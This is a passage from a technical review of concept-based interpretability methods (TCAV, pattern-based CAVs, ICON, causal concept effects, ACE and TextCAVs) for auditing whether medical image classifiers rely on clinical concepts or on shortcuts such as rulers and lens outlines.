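An intermediate layer keeps rough information about where things are in the image. If its output is 512 grids of 14 by 14 values, a CAV has a separate weight for each of the 512 features at each of the 196 positions. If most of the example photographs for "haemorrhage" happen to show bleeding above the optic disc, the CAV's large weights may be at those positions, and it would then represent "haemorrhage above the disc".

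Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by arranging the CAV as a grid again and computing the length of the vector at each position:

$$n_{r,c} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{r,c,d}^{2}}$$

They call these lengths the spatial norms. Where the norm is near zero, the gradient at that position cannot affect the sensitivity. If the concept can appear anywhere in the image, the map of these norms should ideally be even. However, they caution that a map averaged over many training runs may look even when the maps for individual CAVs do not, so the individual maps are worth checking too.

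They tested the effect on Elements, a collection of artificial images they built from coloured and textured shapes. One of its classes was "striped triangles on the left". CAVs trained on images with stripes on the left scored high for this class, while CAVs trained on stripes on the right often scored no higher than random ones. A general CAV for stripes would not have shown this difference.

CAVs tied to one position could be useful in an audit. Because grade 3 retinopathy depends partly on haemorrhages in all four quadrants, an auditor could train one CAV per quadrant and test whether the grade 3 logit responds to bleeding in each.

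When a concept's position in the image should not matter, the analyst can flip the example images at random, or average each grid of activations into one number before training the classifier. In the study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, averaging raised the accuracy of ordinary classifiers from 83% to 85%. The share of the positive evidence that came from the object rose from 16% to 19%, which is still low. Averaging is the wrong choice for a concept defined by its position, such as the dark corners that a round lens leaves in a photograph.

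### The source of the examples

An analyst who takes positive images from one hospital and negative images from another will probably get a vector that separates the hospitals, which are easy to tell apart from chest X-rays. Both sets should therefore come from the same source, but the analyst still has to choose that source.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined how much the choice of example images matters. They used one network that recognizes scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, and two public collections of photos with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock",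 it was slightly negative. For comparison, about 95% of pairs of random vectors in a 512-dimensional space have a cosine similarity within 0.09 of zero.

So two auditors can follow the same procedure with the same network and concept, get good accuracy, and test nearly unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image collections cause this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They did not compare TCAV scores, which could still agree because two nearly perpendicular vectors can have sensitivities with the same sign. They did find that explanations changed between collections when they used a simpler method, which explains predictions by the objects labelled in an image. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

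They recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data, and add that an explanation applies only to images like the examples. For an auditor, these two points can conflict. Suppose a retinopathy network was trained on photographs from a desktop camera, and a clinic wants to use it with a handheld one. Examples from the desktop camera would show how the network represents haemorrhages in images like its training data. But the clinic's patients are the ones at risk, so the examples should come from the handheld camera, or from both cameras with a separate CAV for each.

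Tissue images are likely to cause problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that gradient-based heatmaps are sensitive to the scanner, the stain and the institution. TCAV may well share this problem, because it also uses gradients and its CAVs depend on the same activations. At a minimum, an auditor should label a few dozen images from the audited hospital and check whether the concept classifier still works on them.

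### The melanoma check

In the 2025 version of their paper, Nicolson and colleagues applied checks of this kind to skin cancer. They based their experiment on an earlier study by Yan and colleagues, but that study's images are not public, so they built a similar case from public data. They trained a ResNet50 on the ISIC 2019 collection to tell melanoma from everything else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on validation images. They took 12 clinical concepts from derm7pt, where experts have labelled each structure as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. They labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: dark corners, dark rectangular borders and rulers. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs, each with a different random selection of negative images.

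With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used negatives in which the experts had labelled the structure as absent, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The classifiers for the possible shortcuts reached 80% to 90%, presumably because a ruler is easier to recognize than an atypical pigment network. The problem with the 200 lesions above is more likely when a medical concept is hard to decode. If a layer represents melanoma more clearly than streaks, the easiest way to separate the two sets is by diagnosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, and argue for using only concepts that are easy to learn.

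Atypical and irregular structures nevertheless had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as textbooks would suggest. Many of the scores also agreed across layers, whichever negative examples were used to train the CAVs. But CAVs from classifiers barely better than guessing gave much the same scores as CAVs from more accurate ones, so the agreement with textbooks did not show that the CAVs were any good, or that the network works like a dermatologist.

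Nicolson and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs. Regular and irregular versions of a structure are opposites, so their CAVs should point in different directions. With "absent" negatives, however, these pairs were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with those for all other concepts. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

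Their explanation is that the opposed concepts share the same negative images. Difference of means shows how this could work. Measure all activations from the average of the whole collection, and let $r$, $i$ and $n$ be the averages for images with regular vessels, irregular vessels and no vessels. The two CAVs, before scaling, are $r - n$ and $i - n$, and their dot product is

$$(r - n)\cdot(i - n) = r\cdot i - r\cdot n - i\cdot n + n\cdot n$$

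Suppose the three averages are perpendicular to one another and equally long. Then all the terms except $n \cdot n$ are zero, and the cosine is 0.5, even though regular and irregular vessels have nothing in common in this example. With random negatives, $n$ is close to zero, so the shared part nearly vanishes.

The CAVs could also be similar because both partly encode the presence of visible vessels. That would be a real medical concept, but not the labelled one. An analyst would test irregularity itself better by training on irregular against regular vessels, as in a relative CAV.

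Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. The CAVs trained with random negatives hardly detected their concepts, and the CAVs trained with "absent" negatives did not seem to represent theirs. This conclusion seems right, even though it meant discarding scores that looked correct.

The CAVs for the possible shortcuts did better. In early layers, their spatial norms were high in the corners for dark corners, but only along the top edge for dark borders. The medical concepts had their highest norms in the centre, where the lesion is. Since a dark border can appear on any side, the team suspected that most of the examples showed it on the same side, and trained new CAVs with randomly flipped images. Accuracy improved and more scores became significant, but the norms for dark borders remained lopsided.

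Even these better CAVs gave mostly inconclusive results. There was weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners. For rulers, the score was above the random baseline at one layer and below it at a later layer. The first score would mean that a ruler makes the network more likely to predict melanoma, and the second that it makes this less likely. The accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point, so they gave no reason to trust one layer's score over the other's.

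These results do not refute Lucieri and colleagues, who tested a different network, had more positive images available for each derm7pt concept, and may have better CAVs. However, Nicolson and colleagues list that study among those that would have benefited from the same checks, and their own experiment shows that CAVs that fail these checks can still produce scores that agree with textbooks.

### Looking at what a vector represents

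Lucieri and colleagues sorted their test images along the CAVs for several structures, including irregular streaks, showed the five highest and five lowest for each, and found the order convincing. But a viewer who knows which concept a vector is named after tends to see that concept in the images, and the five most extreme images may be unusual. It would be more convincing to show images from the whole range, in order, to a dermatologist who doesn't know the name and ask what changes along the row. If the dermatologist says the images look increasingly malignant, the vector should be renamed to reflect that.

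Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found localization maps more useful than sorted images for spotting stray features. They make a map by multiplying each activation by the matching weight of the CAV and adding up the products at each position. They also spread the constant from the linear classifier behind the CAV evenly over the positions, so that the map's values add up to that classifier's score for the image. Their maps showed that the vector for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. A map for irregular streaks should ideally highlight the edge of the lesion.

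A more ambitious check is to generate images along the vector, as Clough and colleagues did for one heart. The chest X-ray study *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* trains CAVs on the internal numbers of an autoencoder, using 250 X-rays that have a given label and 250 that don't. It then adds the CAV to the numbers for one patient's X-ray, or subtracts it from them, and decodes the result into a new picture. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, this made the heart in the picture visibly larger or smaller. A radiologist can judge such a picture at a glance, and could notice if a pacemaker appeared along with the larger heart.

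To measure the quality of the pictures, the study compared the area that changed with a radiologist's outline of the finding. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. For cardiomegaly, an average of several CAVs from one collection scored 0.36, compared with 0.29 for an existing method that follows the gradient of a disease classifier. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the average scored only 0.04, compared with 0.10. For nodules, it scored practically zero. The study suggests that the autoencoder blurs small details and that small findings occur in different parts of the lung, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same place. The assumption about position matters here too, because adding the same vector to every X-ray can enlarge a heart but can hardly put a nodule where a particular patient might have one.

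The study also compared atelectasis CAVs from two collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health and one called CheXpert. Single CAVs from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of 0.10, and the similarity between averages of several CAVs reached 0.41. Random vectors typically had similarities within 0.03 of zero, so the study describes even 0.10 as very high, although two vectors with that similarity are 84 degrees apart.

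These pictures show what a CAV represents in the autoencoder, but a separate diagnostic network could encode heart size quite differently. Clough and colleagues avoided this problem because their disease classifier used the autoencoder's numbers directly as its input. The chest X-ray study also used disease labels as its concepts, so its vectors for "cardiomegaly" may reflect anything else that patients with that label have in common.

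## Does a high score show that the network relies on the concept?

A network relies on a concept if its output changes when the concept is added to or removed from the image. A TCAV score is based on how the output responds to a small step in activation space. A high score is therefore evidence of reliance only if that step resembles the change in activations when the concept appears in the image. Choosing examples carefully makes this resemblance more likely, but researchers have found several ways the two can still differ.

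### Vectors that carry a second concept

A CAV is entangled if it also encodes a concept other than the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for "red" entangled with "triangle" if images with triangles always lie further along it than images without. They studied how entanglement affects TCAV with Elements, their collection of artificial images, because they could control which shapes had which colours. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second network's training images, only triangles could be red. In the third's, red and triangles always occurred together.

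The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape alone. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and not all triangles were red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use red and that entanglement made the score misleading.

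The network doesn't need red, but it may still use it. In its training images, every red striped shape was a triangle, so colour was a useful clue. The network could give a blue striped triangle a logit of 4 and a red one a logit of 6, and classify both correctly. One could test this by recolouring the triangles and recording the logits, which is easy with artificial images. A red striped square would be an even better test because the network never saw one in training.

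Nicolson and colleagues would still use CAVs despite entanglement, but they recommend computing the similarities between related concepts and remembering that a high score for one may come from another. An analyst can also subtract the overlap. Suppose the unit vectors for "red" and "triangle" have a cosine of 0.4, and the sensitivities are 0.5 for red and 1.0 for triangle. Removing the triangle component from the red vector leaves a sensitivity of 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.1, before rescaling the vector to unit length, so most of red's apparent effect came from the overlap. But this assumes that the overlap belongs to "triangle". If the network responded to colour, the subtraction would remove part of a real effect.

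The overlap can come from the example images or from the network. If all the red examples are triangles, adding red squares and circles will help. If the network learned a single direction for both concepts because they always occurred together in training, better examples may not separate them. A retinopathy network could have this problem if laser scars appeared in its training images only in eyes with grade 4 disease.

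### Classifiers that point the wrong way

Entanglement is not needed for a CAV to mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that $c$ is the amount of haemorrhage in a photograph and $d$ is how dark the photograph is:

$$a_1 = c + d, \qquad a_2 = d, \qquad \text{output} = a_1 + 2a_2$$

Substituting gives an output of $c + 3d$, so each extra unit of haemorrhage raises the output by 1.

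A linear classifier can recover $c$ perfectly by computing $a_1 - a_2$. Its weights, and therefore the CAV, are (1, −1). The gradient of the output is (1, 2), so the sensitivity before scaling is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 for every image, which makes the TCAV score 0. It looks as if haemorrhages lower the grade, although adding one always raises the output.

The classifier correctly uses $a_2$ to cancel out the darkness. The problem arises when the analyst treats its weights as a direction to move in. A step along (1, −1) raises $a_1$ by 1 and lowers $a_2$ by 1. For a photograph, that would mean 2 units more haemorrhage and 1 unit less darkness, which changes the output by 2 − 3 = −1.

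Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept a distractor. They propose pattern-based vectors, using an idea from neuroimaging. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations. A pattern-based vector comes from the reverse, predicting each activation $a_j$ from the label $t$:

$$h_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_j,\, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

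For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the difference of means. In the example, if photographs with and without haemorrhages are equally dark on average, $a_2$ has the same average in both sets. The vector is then (1, 0), which gives the correct sensitivity of 1.

Pattern-based vectors also avoid a problem with scale. If one activation has values a thousand times larger than another's, a classifier needs only a tiny weight for it, even if the concept mainly affects that activation. In a simulation of this case, the ordinary CAV diverged from the true direction. Putting all activations on the same scale first reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often omit this step.

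The vectors were tested on real networks using pairs of images with and without a concept. The change in activations between the two images served as the true direction. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts of artificial birds. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction, while the ordinary classifiers were better at separating the images. Choosing a CAV by its accuracy is therefore risky, since a more accurate classifier can point further from the concept.

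The artificial birds are a favourable case because the computer chose their other body parts at random, whereas distractors in medical archives are often correlated with the concept. Suppose the photographs with haemorrhages average 1 unit more haemorrhage but 0.5 units less darkness. The difference of means in $(a_1, a_2)$ is then (0.5, −0.5), the same wrong direction as before. Pattern-based vectors therefore handle distractors that are uncorrelated with the concept, but they depend heavily on balanced example sets. Computing both kinds of vector takes little extra work, and if their sensitivities have opposite signs, the auditor should not trust either without further tests.

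### Layers that disagree

An analyst has to choose a layer, but reliance is a property of the whole network. Ideally, a step along a concept's CAV at one layer would have the same effect as a step along its CAV at a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call such CAVs consistent, and prove that two CAVs can be consistent for all images only if the part of the network between their layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats at intervals of exactly the earlier CAV. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form.

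Nicolson and colleagues also searched for consistent vectors directly. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, they adjusted the later layer's vector step by step to match the effect of the earlier layer's vector as closely as possible, but a mismatch remained. The ordinary CAVs matched less well than the adjusted vector but better than random vectors, so the CAVs had something in common. The researchers suspect that CAVs at different layers represent different parts of the same concept.

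The TCAV scores can then contradict each other across layers, even if every layer encodes the concept well. In one Elements network, shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes at the second-last layer tested but had no influence at earlier ones.

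To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues counted how often a concept's significant scores fell on the same side of the baseline from random CAVs. If $p$ is the share of layers with a score above the baseline, the consistency is

$$|\,2(p - 0.5)\,|$$

It is 1 if the sign is the same at all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. For example, it is 0.5 if scores are above the baseline at six of eight layers.

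| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The means correspond to about 92% and 93% of layers agreeing with the majority. That is much better than chance, since coin tosses at five layers would give a mean consistency of about 0.38. But for roughly one in four or one in seven combinations of concept and class, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An analyst who tests a single layer cannot tell whether other layers would disagree, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several. They found the contradictory scores for rulers in their melanoma check only because they had tested more than one layer.

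Agreement between layers is limited evidence that the network relies on the concept. A CAV for irregular streaks may mostly encode melanoma at every layer, and the scores could then agree even if the network doesn't rely on streaks. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Changing the concept in the image would have only one effect on the output, after passing through all the layers, so if the scores disagree, at least some of them don't describe that effect.

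### Correlated concepts in the audit set

In *ICON decomposition*, a preprint from August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues attribute many of these failures to testing one concept at a time, because each score then also reflects the diagnosis and any correlated concepts. Their method, ICON, examines all the concepts together and includes the diagnosis as one of them. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the others.

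The analyst needs a few hundred images with a label for every concept. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with a row for each image, and $C'$ the table of concepts plus the diagnosis, with every column scaled to the same variance. A standard technique called partial least squares finds a mixture of activations $u$ and a mixture of concepts $v$ that vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{u,\,v}\; \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\; C'v) \quad \text{with } \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

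The method subtracts this pair from the data, looks for the next one, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second step divides the explained variance among the named concepts. Within each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their weight in the mixture. The first concept gets all the variance it can explain, the second gets only what it explains beyond the first, and so on. Suppose sex alone explains 30% of a mixture's variance, income alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 31%. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 30% and income gets 1%. In the opposite order, income would get 10% and sex 21%. ICON adds up these amounts over all pairs to get each concept's share of the layer's variance, and reports the rest as unexplained. With the unexplained part included, the shares always add up to 1, which makes them comparable between layers and between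 yes-or-no concepts and measured ones.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated brain images made of simple shapes, for which they could compute the right answer. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image. Another 60 were correlated with one of those 15 but had no effect of their own. They trained 90 networks and analysed each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error in the table is the share of importance, from 0 to 1, that a method gave to the wrong concepts.

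| Layer | ICON | Best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The methods compared with ICON included linear probes, ordinary CAVs and pattern-based CAVs. As the correlation between irrelevant and real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed. Rane and colleagues caution that probe and CAV scores were never meant as shares of variance, so some of their error is a difference in scale. This caveat does not apply to the classical regression measures, which performed best among the other methods in the table. ICON was clearly better than these measures inside the network, but it still misallocated between a fifth and a third of the importance.

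A regression measure did slightly better at the output, so an auditor who only wants to know which concepts the output varies with can regress the logit on all the concepts at once, without examining activations.

### ICON on skin lesions

The second experiment used real skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection. Rane and colleagues pasted the outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. ICON's importance for the lens at the output rose with this percentage, from about 0% to 43% of the total for all the listed concepts and diagnoses. The lens also improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, which confirms that the networks had learned to use it.

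The next test used the clean network, trained without any lenses, and image sets in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. An equal share among the 18 concepts and diagnoses would be 5.6%. The scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated.

A similar test used a timestamp that no network had seen in training. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%, and ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set. So pattern-based vectors don't solve this problem. Three of the people who proposed them also helped develop ICON.

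This is strong evidence that the make-up of the audit set can produce a high score by itself. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages TCAV because it uses the last two layers, where TCAV scores tend towards 0 or 1 for every concept. Rane and colleagues also assume that the clean network has exactly zero reliance on the lens because its training images contained none. An unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output, though. A dark ring, for example, might resemble dark pigment closely enough to raise the melanoma logit. They could have tested this assumption by pasting the lens into some images and comparing the clean network's output before and after.

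### ICON on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also tried ICON on two networks for brain scans from UK Biobank, with 30 concepts such as sex, blood pressure, income and scanner settings. They compared it only with linear probes, because CAV methods score yes-or-no concepts and measured ones on different scales.

The first network was trained to tell binge drinkers from people who never binge. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing beyond it. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking and several health-related concepts highly too. To check, the team trained a new network on a sample in which drinking was unrelated to sex. Its accuracy was only 53.3%.

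The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original sample, about 0.23, supports the same conclusion. If half the participants are men and half are binge drinkers, guessing from sex alone would be correct (1 + 0.23)/2, or about 61.5%, of the time. The network was no more accurate than this, even though it had a full brain scan.

The second network estimated a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the difference between estimated and true age, called the brain-age gap, indicates how fast a brain is ageing. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the estimates to true age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex, reaction time, income and blood pressure.

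Two further checks mostly supported ICON. In the first, the team selected groups of participants in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. If the network had used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should have risen. For the six concepts they could test this way, the average error changed by at most 0.069 years, and no change was statistically significant. They could not test employment status, the probe's top concept after age, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

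The second check asked whether the estimates were still related to a concept after accounting for age and the other selected concepts. The three concepts that passed, scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, were ICON's top three after age. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because blood pressure, which ICON ranked fifth, only narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a limit of 0.0063.

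ICON's main figure, the 77% attributed to true age, is also less informative than it seems. True age is credited with all the variance it shares with other concepts, so the figure is close to the network's own $R^2$ of 0.75 and mostly restates how accurate the network is. The brain-age gap, which is the quantity researchers want to use, lies in the remaining 23%. A fairer summary is that 30 concepts explained almost none of that gap, and what does explain it is still an open question.

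### The assumptions behind ICON

Rane and colleagues say that giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, because the data cannot determine which of two correlated concepts it belongs to. They chose this rule to avoid false alarms, but an auditor looking for shortcuts may consider a missed one worse. Suppose a network relies on rulers, and nearly all melanoma images in the audit set contain one. If the diagnosis gets the larger weight, it also gets credit for most of the variance that rulers explain, and the shortcut looks harmless. Poor labels can have a similar effect. If the network relies on smoking but the smoking records are unreliable, a well-recorded concept correlated with smoking, such as income, may get the credit.

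The simulation could not reveal this weakness because the concepts that affected the image were all independent of one another, and the concepts correlated with them had no effect of their own. The strongest contributor was therefore usually the right one. A harder test would include two correlated concepts that both affect the output.

ICON also describes variation across a set of images without changing them. At an inner layer, a concept can explain much of the variance without reaching the output, as the lens did in the early layers of the clean network. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through the layers to the output. Even at the output, a large share of the variance only means that the output and the concept vary together after accounting for the other listed concepts. Camera type could be responsible for both, and ICON would not reveal this if nobody had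 recorded the camera type.

The unexplained share gives some warning of missing concepts. In the skin cancer networks, it was about 80% or more at the inner layers, and it was still 55% at the output of the clean network. But an unexplained share can also arise because the network encodes a listed concept non-linearly, and ICON cannot distinguish between the two causes. So far, the evidence comes only from ICON's developers. They describe it as a way to nominate concepts for targeted tests, and it seems well suited to that. Such tests also help guard against deliberate deception, since people can manipulate concept scores.

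### Changing the concept in the image

The most direct test of reliance is to add the concept to an image, or remove it, and run the network again. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the average result of such a test for a concept $C$ and a classifier's output $f(I)$ on an image $I$:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

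The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone makes the concept present in an image, rather than selecting images in which it already occurs. Suppose a network gives lesions photographed with a ruler an average melanoma probability of 0.60 and those without a ruler 0.25. Some of this 0.35 difference may come from the lesions themselves, because doctors mostly use rulers for suspicious ones. If adding a ruler to every image gives an average of 0.40, and removing it from every image gives 0.36, the causal concept effect is 0.04. For a concept with several levels, the same formula compares two of them, so an auditor could measure how much a retinopathy network's output changes between 5 and 25 haemorrhages in a quadrant.

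According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), this measure captures a causal relationship, while TCAV captures only an association. This slightly understates what TCAV measures. TCAV's sensitivity does describe the effect of a change, but the change is to the activations, and its direction comes from an association in the example images.

An average effect can hide opposite effects in different patients. If a ruler raises the probability by 0.3 for half of the lesions and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the causal concept effect is zero. The auditor should therefore also look at the individual changes. The choice of images to alter also matters. In the lens experiment, accuracy rose because the lens appeared only in melanoma images. To estimate the harm, the auditor would paste the lens into images of benign lesions and count the false alarms.

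Editing an image to add or remove a concept can introduce other changes. A pasted ruler may have unnaturally sharp edges, and removing one means inventing the skin underneath. To help separate the effect of the ruler from that of the pasting, the auditor could make a sham edit by pasting a plain strip of the same size and brightness in the same place, then subtract its effect from the ruler's. Findings inside a lesion or a retina are harder to edit convincingly. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* describes approximating such edits with generative models, which can produce images with a chosen concept. But a generative model trained on ordinary archives may have learned that irregular streaks go with melanoma, and could darken the lesion while adding streaks. The entanglement would then be in the image generator instead of the CAV, although a dermatologist might notice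 it in the pictures.

Covering part of the image is cruder but needs no generative model. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check concept explanations of retinal photographs. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The study tested MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answers questions about the photograph. Both systems report concepts, and the study did not test a diagnostic classifier.

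Researchers divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. For each copy, they recorded how much the system's response for each concept changed. They then trained a small model to predict these changes from the pattern of covered regions, giving more weight to copies that still resembled the original. If a response is based on the right evidence, it should change more when more of the relevant area is covered.

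The vision-language model did fairly well on this test for blood vessels. The correlation between covering relevant areas and the change in response ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across the four collections. For lesions, it was only 0.18 to 0.45, compared with 0.41 to 0.62 for MedSAM. These results may make the vessel responses look better than they are, because vessels run through most of the retina and covering almost any region hides some of them.

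Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, which should not affect the explanations. With MedSAM, the explanations for the optic disc before and after adding the date overlapped almost completely (0.96 to 0.98 out of 1). For vessels, the logo reduced the overlap to between 0.25 and 0.43. A similar check would be useful for a diagnostic network, since hospitals print dates and logos on images.

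An auditor could test whether a retinopathy network relies on haemorrhages by covering each one with a close-fitting patch and comparing the change in the grade's logit with the change caused by a same-sized patch on healthy retina. The regions in *ConceptSMILE* are too large for this, because one region might contain a haemorrhage, several exudates and part of a vessel. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches can create patterns that would not appear in a real eye, and suggest filling the covered areas with realistic retina instead. They state that their results do not prove causation, and that 40 photographs and three concepts are only enough for a first demonstration. No ophthalmologist took part in the evaluation.

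## Can concepts be found without listing and labelling them first?

Testing a melanoma network for rulers, ink and dark corners doesn't show how it responds to a pink tint, and auditors don't collect example images of a shortcut they don't suspect. ICON's unexplained share can be a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing. Researchers have tried to get candidate concepts from the images, from the vocabulary of another model, or from the network's activations. This saves the work of building example sets by hand, but someone still has to check that a concept's name fits and that the network relies on it.

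### Grouping pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that needs only a trained classifier and some images of one class. ACE cuts each image into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a program that includes ACE, uses 50 images per class by default and cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives 7,250 segments, some large enough to show an object and others only a detail. The classifier then processes each segment, and a clustering algorithm sorts the segments into 10 groups by the similarity of their activations. ACE discards the segments that fit their group badly and uses the rest as positive examples for a TCAV score.

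The groups have scores but no names, so a person has to look at the pictures in each group and decide what they have in common. This should work well when the shortcut is a separate object. A group of ruler segments, for example, would be obvious even to someone who had not thought to look for rulers.

The structures inside a skin lesion are much less suitable for segmentation because they overlap. One patch of a mole may contain a pigment network, dots and a bluish-white veil, and cutting it into smaller pieces doesn't separate them. Other concepts describe the whole lesion, so no single segment can show them. Lucieri and colleagues, for example, defined asymmetry by the lesion's outline and the distribution of its structures and colours. In retinal photographs, small segments have to be enlarged to the network's fixed input size, which could make a microaneurysm look like a haemorrhage.

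Ghorbani and colleagues concede that automatic segmentation can return segments that are meaningless or that mix several textures and objects. A person could pick out the meaningful segments instead, but that would bring back much of the work ACE was meant to avoid. When Janik and colleagues grouped patches of heart scans in a similar way, one group only partly matched the right ventricle. ACE's scores also have all the weaknesses of TCAV scores, so an auditor who found a group of rulers would still need to paste rulers into other images and check whether the classifier's output changed.

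### Replacing example images with words

Because a vision-language model represents images and phrases in the same space, an auditor can type in a concept instead of collecting example images of it.

*Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model* (Chanwoo Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023; not the Kim who developed TCAV) describes MONET, a dermatology model trained on 105,550 skin images with text from the medical literature. MONET scores each image by how well it represents a given concept (University of Washington, *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, 2024). The team reports that dermatologists confirmed the labels were accurate, and that MONET did better than models trained on hand-labelled concepts. Others have since trained similar models, such as DermLIP, described in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI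 models*.

*DDxBasis* (2026) separately checks MONET's names. It places skin lesions on six axes, such as one from dermatofibroma to actinic keratosis, and uses MONET to name both ends of each axis. Dermatologists had marked five structures on 2,590 lesions, so five of the names could be checked, and four fitted. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at least four of the five would fit about 19% of the time if each name had an even chance of fitting.

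An auditor can correlate MONET's concept scores with a classifier's outputs. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it also works for commercial products. But if melanomas in the audit set often have ink beside them, ink will correlate with the output of any accurate classifier, even one that ignores ink.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, used the network's internals instead. They trained a linear map $h$ that converts an image's vector in a vision-language model into the diagnostic network's activations for that image. A second map converts activations back. Nobody can run a sentence through the diagnostic network to see what its activations should be, so training also requires a text vector to return to roughly its starting point after a round trip through both maps. The concept vector for a phrase $C$ is then

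$$v_C = h(\Psi(C))$$

where $\Psi(C)$ is the phrase's vector in the vision-language model. The rest of the method ranks phrases by their sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues used the last layer before the logits, where the sensitivity is the same for every image, so testing a new phrase requires no images at all.

They tried this on a chest X-ray network, using 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts. To create a shortcut, they removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and trained a second network on the remaining X-rays. The table shows the topics of the 50 top-ranked sentences for atelectasis.

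| | Ordinary network | Network with planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |

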